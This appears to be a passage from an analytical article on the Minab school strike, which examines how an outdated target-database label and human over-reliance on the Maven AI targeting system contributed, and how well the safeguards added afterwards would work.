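Much of what the two sides say can be true at once. People created the label, left it in the database and approved the strike. Staff may also have looked less carefully because they thought Maven would catch an outdated entry. If so, they treated the lack of an alert as reassurance, as the radiologists in the screening experiments seem to have done when the AI marked nothing. But if Maven had no function for finding outdated records, the lack of an alert was no evidence that the entry was current, just as a missing reply from a broken IFF system is no evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

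The accounts differ more on whether software helped choose the school. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says that language models scanned and summarised documents and were far from able to make targeting decisions. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

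Part of this disagreement may come from the word "recommend". A site can sit on a list for ten years before software moves it near the top for the first day of a war. People chose the site, and software helped determine when to attack it. The software's ranking would add no new evidence that the building was military, although an officer might take it as a second opinion. Just Security warns that Maven may have passed on the old label "with a false aura of analytical confidence".

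It is also unclear whether the people using Maven could see the database warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. A former senior defense official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven. If Maven is the platform with the alerts, it may have displayed the warnings, and people may have chosen to bypass them. If the alerts were on a different platform, Maven may have received the label without the warning. The remedy would be stricter rules in the first case and a better connection between the systems in the second.

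Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the original mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. That may be right about what the software could do. A routine comparison of old and new images might well have found the playground, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But the software would have needed access to current information and an instruction to look for changes, and it apparently had neither for this site.

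The evidence that an outdated record contributed to the Minab school strike is much stronger than the evidence that over-reliance on AI did. The New York Times (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the preliminary inquiry pointed to American responsibility, and that old data or an error on the target list was the likely cause. CNN and the Los Angeles Times later found more details, and satellite images show how the site had changed. The claim of over-reliance on AI rests on one news organisation's interviews with officials about an unpublished report.

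### The unpublished inquiry

An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April. Democratic senators demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An American official told CNN that the delay came from having to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

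In October, Bloomberg reported that the defense secretary's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relayed this. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

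The military also skipped a review that might have helped prevent similar mistakes. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three phases. The first two cover basic facts, such as whether the missile hit its intended target, and in this case analysts finished both within a week. In the third, the DIA usually studies all the available images and intelligence. According to CNN's sources, nobody had ordered that phase by early July, an omission they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. An American official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third phase.

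Central Command restricted the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, although CNN's sources thought the information could help commanders who were still ordering strikes. One source told CNN that officials knew within days that old information was to blame. They could have searched the rest of the list at once for entries of the same age, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

### Why an outdated record is a different kind of error

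In the earlier examples, the software or a sensor misjudged an object in front of it. In Minab, the label was probably correct when someone first entered it. Even perfect recognition software would have labelled the building as part of a military base if shown an image from before the fence went up. Tests of image recognition would not reveal this kind of error, and more accurate software would not fix it without newer images.

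The weapon's accuracy did not protect the school. The missiles appear to have hit the coordinates they were given, so the strike would count as a success if judged by how close they landed to the aim point.

The error also resembles a track that continues after two objects have separated. The military label originally applied to a single compound. After the fence divided it, the database should have kept the label only on the base, but it kept it on the school too. If staff treated the two as one site, correct sensor data about the base could still seem to support a strike on the school.

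Tracking software handles old information better than the target database did. A tracker becomes less certain of an aircraft's position the longer it goes without a new reading. A database could lower its confidence in a label in a similar way. If a share c of military sites changes to another use each year, the chance that a label is still right after t years is

P(still right) = (1 − c)^t

The table shows how many of 1,000 correctly labelled sites would have changed use after a given time. The rates of change are invented because nobody has published the real rate.

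| Share that changes each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 25 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 49 | 96 |

Even a slow rate of change matters on a list with thousands of old entries. The rate probably varies by place. A building on the edge of a base in a growing town is more likely than a missile silo in the desert to become a school, so reviewers could start with sites near homes and roads.

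The base rate works differently here than in air defence. A target list has already been filtered, so most entries should be genuine military sites. Mistakes are therefore rare, which makes reviewers more likely to miss them, and the pace of the first day left little time to review each target.

There was more time to find this error than there is in air defence. The school had been separate for at least nine years, and nothing about the building required a decision within seconds. If studying recent images and public information about a site takes two hours, doing so for 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or one week for 50 analysts. Time was short because of how many targets commanders wanted and when they wanted them.

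Outdated target data was a problem long before Maven. Just Security cites the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly involved an outdated map. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times. Software like Maven speeds up targeting. If 1 percent of the sites on a target list are out of date, a command that strikes 20 sites a day will hit a wrong one about every five days. At 1,000 a day, it will hit about ten on the first day, before anyone can learn from the first mistake.

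An outdated record may not be the whole explanation. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But Erfan says that an image from 2018 already showed a soccer pitch, brightly painted walls and playground markings. If both reports are right, even the old imagery contained signs of a school, and someone must have failed to look at it, misread it, or looked only at the base. Requiring newer images would not help much if nobody examines them.

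The strike can't establish an error rate for Maven or for American targeting. One known mistake among 13,000 targets would be a rate of 0.008 percent, but that mistake killed more than 150 people and drew worldwide attention, while an outdated label on an empty warehouse might never come to light. The figure would also combine errors in the database, the software and human review.

### The checks added afterwards

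Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of another Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The military has also added more publicly available data and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

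The changes differ in whether they bring fresh evidence and whether they can correct the record.

| Change | Does it bring fresh evidence? | Can it correct the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Maven flags inconsistencies | Only if it can read other sources or newer records | No |
| Maven helps to judge a building's use | Yes, if the images are recent | No |
| More open-source data | Yes | Only if an analyst enters the correction |
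| Stricter refreshing of targets | Yes, if someone obtains new information | Yes, if updating the entry is part of the job |

Flagging inconsistencies would help much more if Maven could search the tools where analysts leave notes as well as the official entry. An outdated entry can be internally consistent, so checking it alone would catch little. In Minab, the 2019 note contradicted the official label, and a program that compared the two could have found the conflict. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, so the benefit depends on whether those connections now exist.

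Open-source data is probably the most valuable addition in a case like this. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation published in the Business Standard, found that the school had been visible online for years. A website is also unlikely to contain the same errors as a military database. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

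Many civilian buildings have no website, so the lack of one is weak evidence that a building is military. Online maps can also be out of date, and an enemy who knew that targets were checked against them could register a false clinic or school at a real base. A civilian listing at a target's location should therefore lead someone to look again, but should not remove the target automatically.

Stricter rules for updating target information address the cause most directly, but how well they work will depend on whether commanders can still bypass them. The databases already showed that the information needed an update, and senior officers went ahead anyway. If the new procedure only adds another warning, the same thing could happen at the start of the next campaign. It would be safer for the system to hold a target until someone has looked at a recent image, and to record any exception under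 the name of the officer who allowed it. This would also fit the laws of war, which require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target and, as Just Security notes, to presume when in doubt that a building such as a school is civilian.

The main weakness is that Maven still can't correct outdated information in the official database. An analyst may follow Maven's flag and take a school off one day's list, but if nobody changes the entry, the school can reappear on another list or in another system that uses the same data. If Maven could rewrite the database by itself, one false correction could spread to every user. It might be better for Maven to suspend an entry in every connected system until an analyst corrects or confirms it.

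None of the reported changes restores the civilian-harm staff that the Pentagon cut, although more flags will need more people to examine them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are no longer military, and Maven flags 70 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Analysts must then examine about 57 flagged targets, seven of which are no longer military. The other three that are no longer military go forward without a flag.

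Those three may get even less attention than before, because staff now know that Maven checks for outdated information. Some people at Central Command reportedly relied on it for this before it had the ability. How far staff can rely on it now depends on what share of outdated information it catches, which neither the military nor Palantir has published. Either could measure this by giving Maven a list of sites known to have changed use, mixed with many that have not, and counting how many of each it flags.
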